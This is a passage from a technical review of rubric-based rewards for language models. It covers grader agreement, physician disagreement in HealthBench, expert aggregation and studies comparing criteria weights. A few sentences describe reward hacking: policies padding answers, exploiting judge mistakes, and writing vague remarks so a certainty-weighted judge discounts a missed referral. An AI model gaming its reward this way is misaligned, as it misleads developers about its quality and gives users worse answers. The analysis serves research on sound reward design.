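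Using the supervisors' weights brought RubiSCoT's scores only slightly closer to human grades. On 80 theses, the average deviation fell from 11.18% to 10.85% at best, a change that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of supervisors differed by only 4.44%, so most of the gap seems to come from how the system applies the criteria. The scores on a chapter's criteria may also be so highly correlated that changing the weights has little effect.

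### Measuring agreement on marks

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same mark. It can be misleading, because graders who mark almost everything as met will usually agree even if they don't read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each grader gave the same number of "met" marks but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

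Suppose two physicians judge whether the same 100 answers meet a criterion, and they agree on 80. If each marks the criterion as met for 50 answers, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each marks it as met for 90, $p_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. The physicians agree equally often in both cases, but in the second they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Kappa can therefore be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the marks are the same, as *VABench* (2026) warns. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals. On two criteria for language and quality, their average agreement was 0.85 before correction for chance and 0.10 after. A low kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the share of "met" marks.

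The table compares four groups of experts who marked whether answers met criteria. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests research reports written by AI agents. The HealthBench figure is a rough calculation from the 77% share of "met" marks and the 22.5% share of disputed cases that Borgohain and Mariathas report. The ProfBench figure uses a version of kappa for more than two graders.

| Source | Graders | Sample | Kappa |
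|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Physicians | 29,511 cases | about 0.36 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and finance experts | 101 tasks | 0.59 |
| *DRBench Pro* | PhD-level annotators | 3,695 cases | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | Professionals in four fields | 1,127 cases | 0.91 |

Differences in the kind of criterion probably explain much of the range. A typical ProfBench criterion checks whether an answer states that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a particular fund's credit rating. The DRBench Pro graders looked only for required knowledge in the text and were told not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Such tasks test careful reading more than professional judgment. HealthBench's consensus criteria require judgment, such as deciding whether an emergency referral is clear enough. A benchmark can therefore raise its kappa by using easier criteria,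 but it may then no longer test the judgment that made experts necessary.

### The disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer checked against one of the 34 consensus criteria. To find out where the variation came from, they modeled every mark as a sum:

$$\text{mark} = \text{average} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{residual}$$

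A lenient physician has a positive effect, and so does a criterion that most answers meet. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the marks.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that differences in how strictly they grade account for little of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The share for criteria shows only that answers meet some criteria more often than others, which isn't disagreement.

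The paper attributes the residual, 81.8% of the total variance, to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to their inconsistency from one moment to the next. But the model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes differences between answers that physicians agree about. We can roughly estimate how much of the residual is disagreement from the dispute rate. If two physicians split on 22.5% of cases, the average variance within a case is half of that, 0.1125, or 62% of the total. Subtracting the physician share leaves about 60% of the total as disagreement over particular cases, which is still by far the largest part. The other 22 percentage points of the residual are differences between answers that physicians agree about.

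The criterion involved explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so a few badly written criteria do not explain most of the disagreement. Medical specialty also mattered little, as none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference.

Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. The researchers measured an answer's quality by the share of its marks that were "met", and the fitted curve for disagreement peaks at middling quality. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases when more than 94% of an answer's marks were "met", and in 38.5% when fewer than half were. Part of this pattern follows from the measure itself, because an answer's marks can be nearly unanimous only if physicians rarely disagree about it. When the researchers left the case in question out of the quality measure, the effect remained but explained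 only 3% of the variation.

Missing information also increased disagreement. Other physicians had labeled the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. That is an odds ratio of (0.280/0.720)/(0.132/0.868), or about 2.55. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled, an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, perhaps because they expect it to admit the uncertainty.

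Adding details to prompts, such as the feverish baby's temperature and whether it is feeding, might settle some disputes, but most would remain because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes. A conversation meant to test whether the model asks for these details would also no longer do so if the prompt supplied them.

The data have two important limits. First, exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every dispute is a tie. If 90% of all physicians would mark a case as met, two chosen at random would still disagree 18% of the time, and their tie would look the same as one from an evenly divided profession. Second, no physician graded the same case twice, so a dispute could reflect either a lasting difference of opinion or a momentary lapse. Lapses can be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline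 abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What raises agreement

Rating scales leave room for interpretation, since one physician's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google replaced scales with a larger number of specific yes-or-no questions. Graders agreed significantly more, as measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers). The full list took too long for people to complete, so Google had Gemini select the relevant questions for each answer. This kept the gain in agreement and cut the time by more than half, making it faster than using scales.

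Yes-or-no questions were also better than scales at detecting a loss of quality. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, the researchers compared answers based on full health data with answers based on data that lacked key measurements. An automated grader consistently gave the weaker answers lower scores when it used yes-or-no questions, but not reliably when it used scales.

The experiment changed both the format of the questions and their level of detail, so it doesn't show which change helped. HealthBench also uses yes-or-no marks, and its physicians still disagree on more than a fifth of cases. Detail probably matters at least as much as format, but adding it also raises the risk of splitting bias.

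Clearer rubric wording can raise agreement among judges without making their marks more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into parts, found the parts on which five model judges disagreed most, and had another model rewrite them. On a set of graded news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The judges evidently interpreted the rewritten criteria more alike, but no more as the experts did. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets Han and Kim had set in advance.

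Labeling criteria by importance might help graders agree, since they should be able to agree about the essential ones. *Autorubric* compared two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 criteria for reports from three AI research systems.

| Weight of the criterion | Same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.53 |

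The judges agreed least on the minor criteria, so adding many of these to a rubric adds noise as well as weight. Agreement was no higher on core findings than on supporting points. For core findings, kappa was 0.31 on the system with the highest average score, compared with 0.64 on the weakest system. If the same holds in training, scores for the most important criteria may become less reliable as the policy improves, even before it learns to exploit a judge's mistakes.

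The judges also disagreed mostly in one direction. In 75% of the 600 disputed cases, Gemini gave credit and Claude did not. Averaging their marks would reduce random errors, but it would only partly correct a tendency to be too generous.

### Averaging, discussion and Delphi

Averaging works best when experts are trying to measure the same thing and make independent errors. It then divides the typical error by the square root of the number of experts, so averaging five judgments cuts the error by 55%. Averaging can't correct an error that all the experts share. It also has a drawback for weights, which drift toward equality when experts rank the criteria differently.

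Discussion can resolve disagreements that averaging would only hide. If one pediatrician heavily penalizes an answer for recommending aspirin to a child and another ignores it, the second may have forgotten about Reye's syndrome. A short conversation would resolve this, while averaging their scores would halve the deserved penalty. However, a senior or talkative expert may persuade the others without a good reason.

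The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This usually continues for a few rounds. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers, after the researchers adjusted them, ranged from 167 to 360.

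Convergence doesn't prove accuracy, since people may move toward the middle just to avoid standing out. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups' answers with correct ones. The groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. A panel choosing weights has no correct answers to compare with.

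*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses part of this approach to check rubrics. Five simulated experts independently propose what a good answer should achieve, then rate every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. Low ratings across all objectives identify criteria that serve none of them. Human experts could do the same before discussing weights, and they would be less likely to share blind spots than experts simulated by a single model.

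### Weighting experts by their track record

If some experts are more accurate than others, their judgments should perhaps count for more. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, measures accuracy with test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The weight of expert $e$ is then

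$$w_e \propto \begin{cases} C_e\, I_e & \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The calibration score $C_e$ is high if the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges miss about two of the answers, and an expert whose ranges miss ten scores close to zero. The information score $I_e$ is higher for narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below the cutoff $\alpha$ get no weight.

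Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the new questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. Robert Clemen had argued in 2008, using fewer studies, that the method had no clear advantage on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights.

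Rubric weights pose a more basic problem because the method needs answers that an analyst can look up, and no record shows how much comfort advice is worth as much as one urgent referral. A pediatrician might estimate infection rates accurately and still hold unusual views about how much inconvenience a family should accept to avoid a small risk. Scoring experts by how closely they match the rest of the panel wouldn't solve this, because it would assume that the majority is right.

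The method could still help with the facts behind the rubric's weights. A panel could use performance weights to estimate how often a fever in a six-week-old signals a serious infection, then share the estimate with all its members before they assign points. The panel could also test graders on answers containing deliberate errors, since those errors are known in advance.

### Strategic reporting

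An expert who knows how the panel will combine its answers may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five physicians want urgent care to have 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 of a rubric's total weight. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 0.44 and the median is 0.45. If the last physician reports 1.0, the mean rises to 0.53, close to the 0.55 she wants, but the median stays at 0.45.

The change in the mean is large enough to reverse the result. Answer B wins by 0.56 to 0.44 when all the experts report honestly, but Answer A, which includes the referral, wins by 0.53 to 0.47 after the exaggeration. Here the exaggeration helps the safer answer, but an expert who overvalued advice on fluids could exaggerate in the same way.

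The other physicians could do the same. If everyone keeps adjusting, the reports can settle at 0, 0, 0.25, 1 and 1, where nobody can get a result they prefer by changing their own report. The mean is then 0.45, which equals the median of their honest scores, but the individual reports no longer show what most of the physicians believe.

The median removes the incentive. A physician who wants more than 0.45 can't raise the median by reporting an even higher number, because her report is already above it. She can only lower it, by reporting less than 0.45. In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied rules for combining reports when each person has an ideal value on a single scale and likes a result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. He proved that if a rule uses only the reported ideals, treats everyone alike, never rewards a false report, and never chooses a result when another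 would be better for some people and worse for none, it must take the median of the reports and a set of fixed "phantom" votes, one fewer than the number of people. With five physicians and four phantoms, two at 0 and two at 1, the phantoms cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

The theorem covers one number at a time, but a rubric has several weights that must add up to 1. Medians taken separately usually don't add up to 1, so someone has to rescale them. The last physician can then influence the weight for urgent care through her reports on the other criteria.

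| Physician | Urgent care | Home care | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5, honest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Median** | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5, exaggerating | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **New median** | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **New median, rescaled** | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The exaggeration leaves the median for urgent care unchanged but lowers the one for home care. The medians then total 0.95, and dividing by that total raises urgent care to 0.47. This gain is much smaller than with the mean, but it still gives a physician who cares mainly about urgent care a reason to misreport. In 2019, Rupert Freeman and colleagues described a method that moves the phantom votes for all items together until the medians add up to 1. It removes the incentive to misreport for anyone who judges the result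 by its total distance from their own proposal.

Most experts who write rubrics probably have little reason to manipulate them. The risk is greater if a company or a professional society has a stake in which model scores best. Medians also protect against honest mistakes, such as a physician misreading the scale.

Taking the median can discard a minority's judgment even when the minority has a good reason for it. If three physicians give the aspirin criterion no weight and two who have treated Reye's syndrome give it 0.30, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.12. A panel could reduce this risk by exchanging reasons first, as in the Delphi method, and then taking the median of the final weights.

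### When to keep disagreement in the reward

A single set of weights does not show how much the panel disagreed. Of the five honest physicians, three prefer Answer B, one prefers Answer A and one considers them equal. Under the mean weights, B wins by 0.12, and training favors it as strongly as if all five had agreed on that margin.

How to combine expert judgments depends on why the experts disagree. If the cause is inattention or random error, averaging is appropriate because the disagreement carries no useful information. If the experts imagined different circumstances, the rubric can make the criterion conditional. For example, one physician may want an ambulance because she pictures a limp, unresponsive baby, while another pictures an alert one and recommends driving to the hospital. The rubric could reward an answer that explains which signs call for an ambulance. Averaging would give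 half credit for either recommendation alone, and full credit to an answer that made both without explaining when each applies.

If experts understand the case the same way but value things differently, a developer can score each answer separately with each expert's weights. Training could then use only the comparisons on which all or most of the experts agree, much as Pan and colleagues declare a winner only if it wins under every permitted set of weights. If unanimity were required, the comparison between A and B would have no verdict, but a complete answer would still beat both. Many comparisons would go unused, which would weaken the training signal.

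Another option is to use the lowest score any expert gives an answer as its reward. Among the five physicians, A's lowest score is 0.30 and B's is 0.45, while a complete answer gets 1 from everyone. This encourages answers that no expert would reject, but brings back the incentive to exaggerate. A physician who put all her weight on the referral would reduce B's reward to 0.

The reward can also count disputed marks as fractions. If one of two physicians thinks an answer meets a 10-point criterion, the answer could earn 5 points. Choosing one physician's mark at random would give the same average reward but add noise to every update. Discarding disputed cases would make the remaining marks look more reliable but remove many of the borderline answers that a policy most needs training to distinguish.

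Fractions from only two graders are crude, however, and more graders would help most where the first two disagree. Sending only HealthBench's disputed cases to three more physicians would require about 20,000 additional marks, increasing the benchmark's total by a third. Each disputed case would then have a majority, and we could tell a four-to-one split from a three-to-two split.

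## Do better weights produce better models?

Several papers from 2026 compare careful weights with equal weights on language models by changing only the weights and keeping the criteria and the judge the same. They usually check whether the weighted score is higher for the better of two answers, and some then train a policy on that score. Almost all take the weights from a language model or from statistics, not from experts.

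### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest comparison along with the eigenvector method described earlier, which they call Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW). GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the full list of criteria, without seeing any answers. For each pair of criteria, it decides which one should lower an answer's score more if the answer fails it, or that neither matters more. It judges every pair in both orders, since models often favor an item because of its position. If it prefers the same criterion both times, that criterion enters the matrix as $\alpha$ times as important as the other. All remaining pairs get a ratio of 1.

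If the consistency ratio is too high, GPT-4.1 compares every pair of criteria again, using its earlier answers and reasons as context. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. A rubric with 11 criteria takes 110 questions per round, but the same weights apply to every answer to that prompt.

The fixed ratio limits how much one criterion can outweigh the others. If the model ranks $K$ criteria without ties, each gets $\alpha^{2/K}$ times the weight of the next. With the five pieces of advice for the feverish baby and an $\alpha$ of 2, the urgent referral gets only 32% of the weight, so Answer B still beats Answer A. Answer A wins only if $\alpha$ is above about 5.2.

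Yang and colleagues tested the weights against equal weights and seven other methods on six sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. A method earns a point when the better answer scores higher and half a point for a tie. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite marked the criteria, and all nine methods used the same marks. In five of the seven other methods, a model rates the whole list of criteria at once, with numbers or with coarse levels of importance. In MAPLE, several models compare criteria in pairs, and the last method lowers the weight of correlated criteria.

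| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Numbers, asked once | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Numbers, AdaRubric | 77.4 | 59.2 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Numbers, averaged over repeats | 78.0 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
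| Labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Levels from *Chasing the Tail* | 78.2 | 60.4 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Pairs, MAPLE | 78.2 | 60.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Correlation-based | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| **ICW** | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

ICW scored highest on every set. On RubricBench it raised accuracy from 0.771 to 0.795, a gain of 2.4 percentage points (3.1% in relative terms). The largest gain was on Precise-IF, from 0.720 to 0.762, or 4.2 points (5.8%). The results partly support both sides of the old dispute. Unequal weights helped, but numerical weights from a single request added only 0.2 points on average, while weights with three or four coarse levels added about 1.5. Averaging the numbers from repeated requests did as well as using coarse levels, which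 suggests that much of the detail in a single set of numbers is noise.

ICW's gains are less certain than its wins on every benchmark suggest. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they used the test pairs to choose them, ICW had an advantage that the other methods lacked. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because every $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upward beat the strongest competing method on average across four of the benchmarks. Some benchmarks are also small. The ResearchQA figures are consistent with a test of about 170 pairs, so the 2.9-point gain there comes from about five pairs. With four other judges, the average gain over equal weights ranged from 1.0 to 2.3 points.

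The instructions to GPT-4.1 may explain why Precise-IF, which tests obedience to exact instructions, benefited most. GPT-4.1 was told to rank criteria tied to an explicit requirement in the prompt above general quality, and to answer "neutral" if the prompt gave no reason to prefer either criterion. A parent who asks about a fever doesn't say that a referral matters more than fluids, and these instructions leave GPT-4.1 little room to use the medical knowledge needed to rank them.

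### Training on the weights

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO on everyday questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows scores on BiGGen Bench, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Equal | Averaged numbers | Correlation-based | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
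| Qwen2.5-3B, BiGGen | 59.2 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BiGGen | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
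| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

ICW beat equal weights in every comparison, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The paper's most striking figure, a 40.9% improvement on AlpacaEval, is the smallest policy's 6.8-point rise from 16.7 to 23.5. Training with equal weights raised the same policy's score by 2.4 points.

GPT-4.1 chose the weights and also judged all the final tests. The weights may therefore have trained the policies toward GPT-4.1's preferences, which equal weights couldn't do. GPT-4.1-mini graded the criteria during training, and ICW improved its accuracy on answer pairs by an average of 1.0 point, the smallest improvement for any of the judges. Training may have amplified a small improvement in the reward, or GPT-4.1's preferences may account for part of the policies' gain in the final tests. A test with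 expert graders would help separate these explanations.

### Lowering the weight of correlated criteria

The strongest rival ignores importance altogether. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start from the chance that a weighted sum prefers the worse of two answers. Under some assumptions about the errors, they show that

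$$P(\text{wrong}) \le e^{-\Xi/2}, \qquad \Xi = \frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\, w}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is how strongly criterion $k$ tends to favor the better answer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. Good weights make the signal in the numerator large compared with the noise in the denominator. Positively correlated errors between criteria increase the noise.

The best weights depend on $\mu$, and nobody can estimate $\mu$ without knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues therefore use

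$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This rule, called whitening, rescales the marks until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then weights the rescaled marks equally. For uncorrelated criteria, it amounts to the standardization that Dawes recommended. If $m$ criteria have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, each gets $1/\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times the weight of a similar but uncorrelated criterion. Three nearly identical items on fluids would get about 0.58 each. They would total 1.73 instead of 3, so whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

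Whitening can also reduce the weight of criteria that should keep it. Shen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from unlabeled answers, where two criteria may correlate because they repeat each other or because competent answers meet both. If good answers about the baby include the referral and avoid aspirin, both criteria lose weight.

Whitening came second in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but it beat the next three methods by less than 0.2 points on average, so that ranking means little. In the original paper, whitening clearly beat equal weights. With GPT-4o as both rubric writer and judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from the model, and 73.3% with whitening. The order was the same on a second benchmark and with another judge.

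### Importance or duplicates?

ICW's gain could come from recognizing important criteria or from discounting repeated ones. Under its instructions, a duplicate or a restatement of the whole task is less important than a specific requirement that appears only once. One of the paper's examples against equal weights is a rubric that credits the same recommendation three times. Whitening, which uses no information about importance, gained 1.7 points over equal weights, compared with 2.6 for ICW.

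Shen and colleagues removed substantially overlapping criteria before setting weights, and model-assigned importance weights still raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points. This suggests that weighting by importance has some value beyond correcting for overlap. A cleaner test would remove duplicates from the rubrics that Yang and colleagues used, then compare ICW with equal weights again.

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found little benefit from more elaborate weighting. The study used 750 answer pairs from RubricBench, kept the criteria and marks the same, and varied only the method for turning marks into a score. Some of these methods were hierarchical, arranging the criteria in a tree and combining the marks branch by branch.

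| Way of combining the marks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Flat list with whitening | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Hierarchy with whitening | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The only improvement, 0.3 points, equals two pairs. The flat list already used importance scores from 1 to 5, assigned by the model that writes the rubrics, so the experiment shows that whitening adds nothing reliable to importance weights. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues on the same benchmark, where whitening scored 78.0% and coarse importance levels 78.2%. The experiment has no equal-weights version, so it can't show whether the importance scores helped.

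Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the formula, and other results support this. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, rubrics written from the prompt alone gave an accuracy of 42.9%. Their refined rubrics reached 70.0% with equal weights, and whitening added another 3.3 points. Better criteria thus raised accuracy about eight times as much as better weights did, much as Dawes would have predicted.

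### Weighting by certainty

Even an important criterion can receive an unreliable mark. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to marks the judge seems certain of. The judge marks each criterion six times, using a differently worded prompt each time. The majority decides the mark, and the share of "met" votes, $\hat v$, shows how divided the votes were.

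To turn this share into a weight, the method uses conformal calibration, which compares a new judgment with past ones whose correct marks are known. Pan and colleagues used about 2,000 marks from 200 prompts. For each, the error score $s_i$ is the distance between the share of "met" votes and the correct mark. If $s$ is the distance between the new share and the majority mark, the weight is

$$\tilde w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

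where $N$ is the number of past marks. A unanimous vote has an $s$ of 0 and always gets a weight of 1. Suppose the judge was unanimous and correct on 1,600 of 2,000 past marks. A vote of five to one then gets a weight of only 401/2,001, or 0.20. If the new case resembles the past ones, the probability that a mark is correct and still gets a weight of 0.20 or less is at most 20%. Training can break this condition because the policy's answers change, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

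The weights belong to individual answers, so two answers to the same prompt may be scored with different weights. A policy could therefore learn to be vague about whatever it leaves out. If the five pieces of advice for the baby start out with equal weights and all votes are unanimous, Answer B scores 4/5, or 0.80, because it lacks the referral. Suppose B also included a vague remark about doctors, which the judge counted as a referral under one of the six prompts. The referral would still be marked "not met", but its weight would drop from 1 to 0.20, raising B's score to 4/4.2, or 0.95.

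Across five benchmarks and three judges, the full method raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over equal weights. Part of this gain came from better marks, since majority voting with equal weights added 1.2 points. Certainty weights with the original marks added 2.7 points. Weighting by certainty therefore helped about as much as weighting by importance did in ICW, although the judges were different and only some of the benchmarks were the same.

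The reported training gains are much larger. After 150 steps, Qwen3-8B won 76.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons with the full method and 61.9% with equal weights. On GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, it scored 65.7% and 55.1%, respectively. But the full method changes both the marks and the weights, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the weights. The comparison also leaves out the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether training with equal weights improved the model or made it worse.

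### Why training results disagree

Two other papers compared weights in training. *Focal Reward*, which adapts weights as the policy learns, also includes runs with fixed weights. The next table shows the points gained or lost relative to equal weights. Within each row, the criteria and training judge are the same. The importance weights are ICW for Yang and colleagues, and a model's direct ratings for the others.

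| Study | Policy | Test | Importance | Correlation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | BiGGen | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | BiGGen | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BiGGen | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BiGGen | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | BiGGen | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| *Focal Reward* | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six | −0.2 | – |
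| *Focal Reward* | Qwen3-8B | Average of six | +0.6 | – |
| *Focal Reward* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of six | +0.9 | – |

The two Qwen3-4B rows are the most useful comparison, because both teams trained on WildChat prompts. Whitening raised scores by nearly the same amount in both studies, while importance weights raised them in one and slightly lowered them in the other. The pairwise questions don't explain this difference, since Yang and colleagues also gained 1.6 points with averaged direct ratings.

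A more likely explanation is that Shen and colleagues had already split broad criteria and removed overlapping ones, so importance weights had fewer defects to correct. Random variation between runs could also produce differences of this size. The importance weights improved their judges' accuracy by up to 2.4 points but did not improve the trained models, so evidently a more accurate judge of existing answers does not always provide a better reward.

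Evidence from earlier sections also suggests that changing the weights has small effects. Gunjal and colleagues got a slightly higher score after removing importance labels, and the reweighted controls in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the FORK paper did little to stop models from padding their answers. Tailoring weights to each task brought no clear benefit in *RUBAS*, the method for training safer agents. Across three models, one fixed set of weights for all tasks scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety than weights a judge chose for each task, and usefulness differed by at most a point.

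Weights may matter more when they change during training, but the rubric's wording can matter as much. *MetaRubric* revises both, and freezing the wording hurt performance on the hard part of HealthBench more than freezing the weights did.

### Expert, equal and shuffled weights

None of these comparisons tests whether experts' weights produce a better model than equal weights. The closest is the run in which Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, but those labels came from a language model.

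HealthBench could support a direct test because physicians have already weighted its criteria. A developer would train three copies of one policy on the same conversations, with the same criteria and judge. The first copy would get the physicians' weights, and the second would get equal weights. The third would get the physicians' weights shuffled within each rubric, with positive weights exchanged only among good points and negative weights only among faults. This would preserve each criterion's sign and each rubric's total.

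The shuffled version matters because even arbitrary unequal weights change training, for example by breaking ties between rollouts. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to the criteria at random. Lv and colleagues used a similar control when they randomly rewired their prerequisite graph. In the infant rubric, shuffling the pediatrician's swing weights leaves A ahead of B only if the referral keeps its 100 points, which happens in one shuffle out of five.

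HealthBench's official score would be a poor final test, because it uses the physicians' weights and would favor the policy trained on them. Instead, physicians who haven't seen the weights should compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced them. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability would take about 780 comparisons. HealthBench's consensus criteria could serve as a second test. Each version would also need several training runs, and the shuffled version would need several shuffles, because the effects reported so far are often only a point or two.

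If the physicians' weights beat both shuffled and equal weights, the experts' judgments of importance are worth collecting. If the physicians' and shuffled weights do equally well and both beat equal weights, the benefit comes from the weights being unequal, and a developer could get it without asking experts. If all three perform alike, the experts' time would be better spent on the criteria.

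## Which criteria do trained models exploit?

Experts who work on a rubric's criteria rather than its weights need to know which criteria fail in training. Economists have long studied a similar problem among employees whose pay depends on measured results.

### Effort follows the reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone whose job includes important work that nobody can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill what the tests cover.

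In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker finds an hour on either task equally burdensome and is willing to work some hours without extra pay. The job is worthless to the employer if the unmeasured task gets no effort. Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on it pay more than an hour on the other, so the worker spends every hour on it. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favor either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

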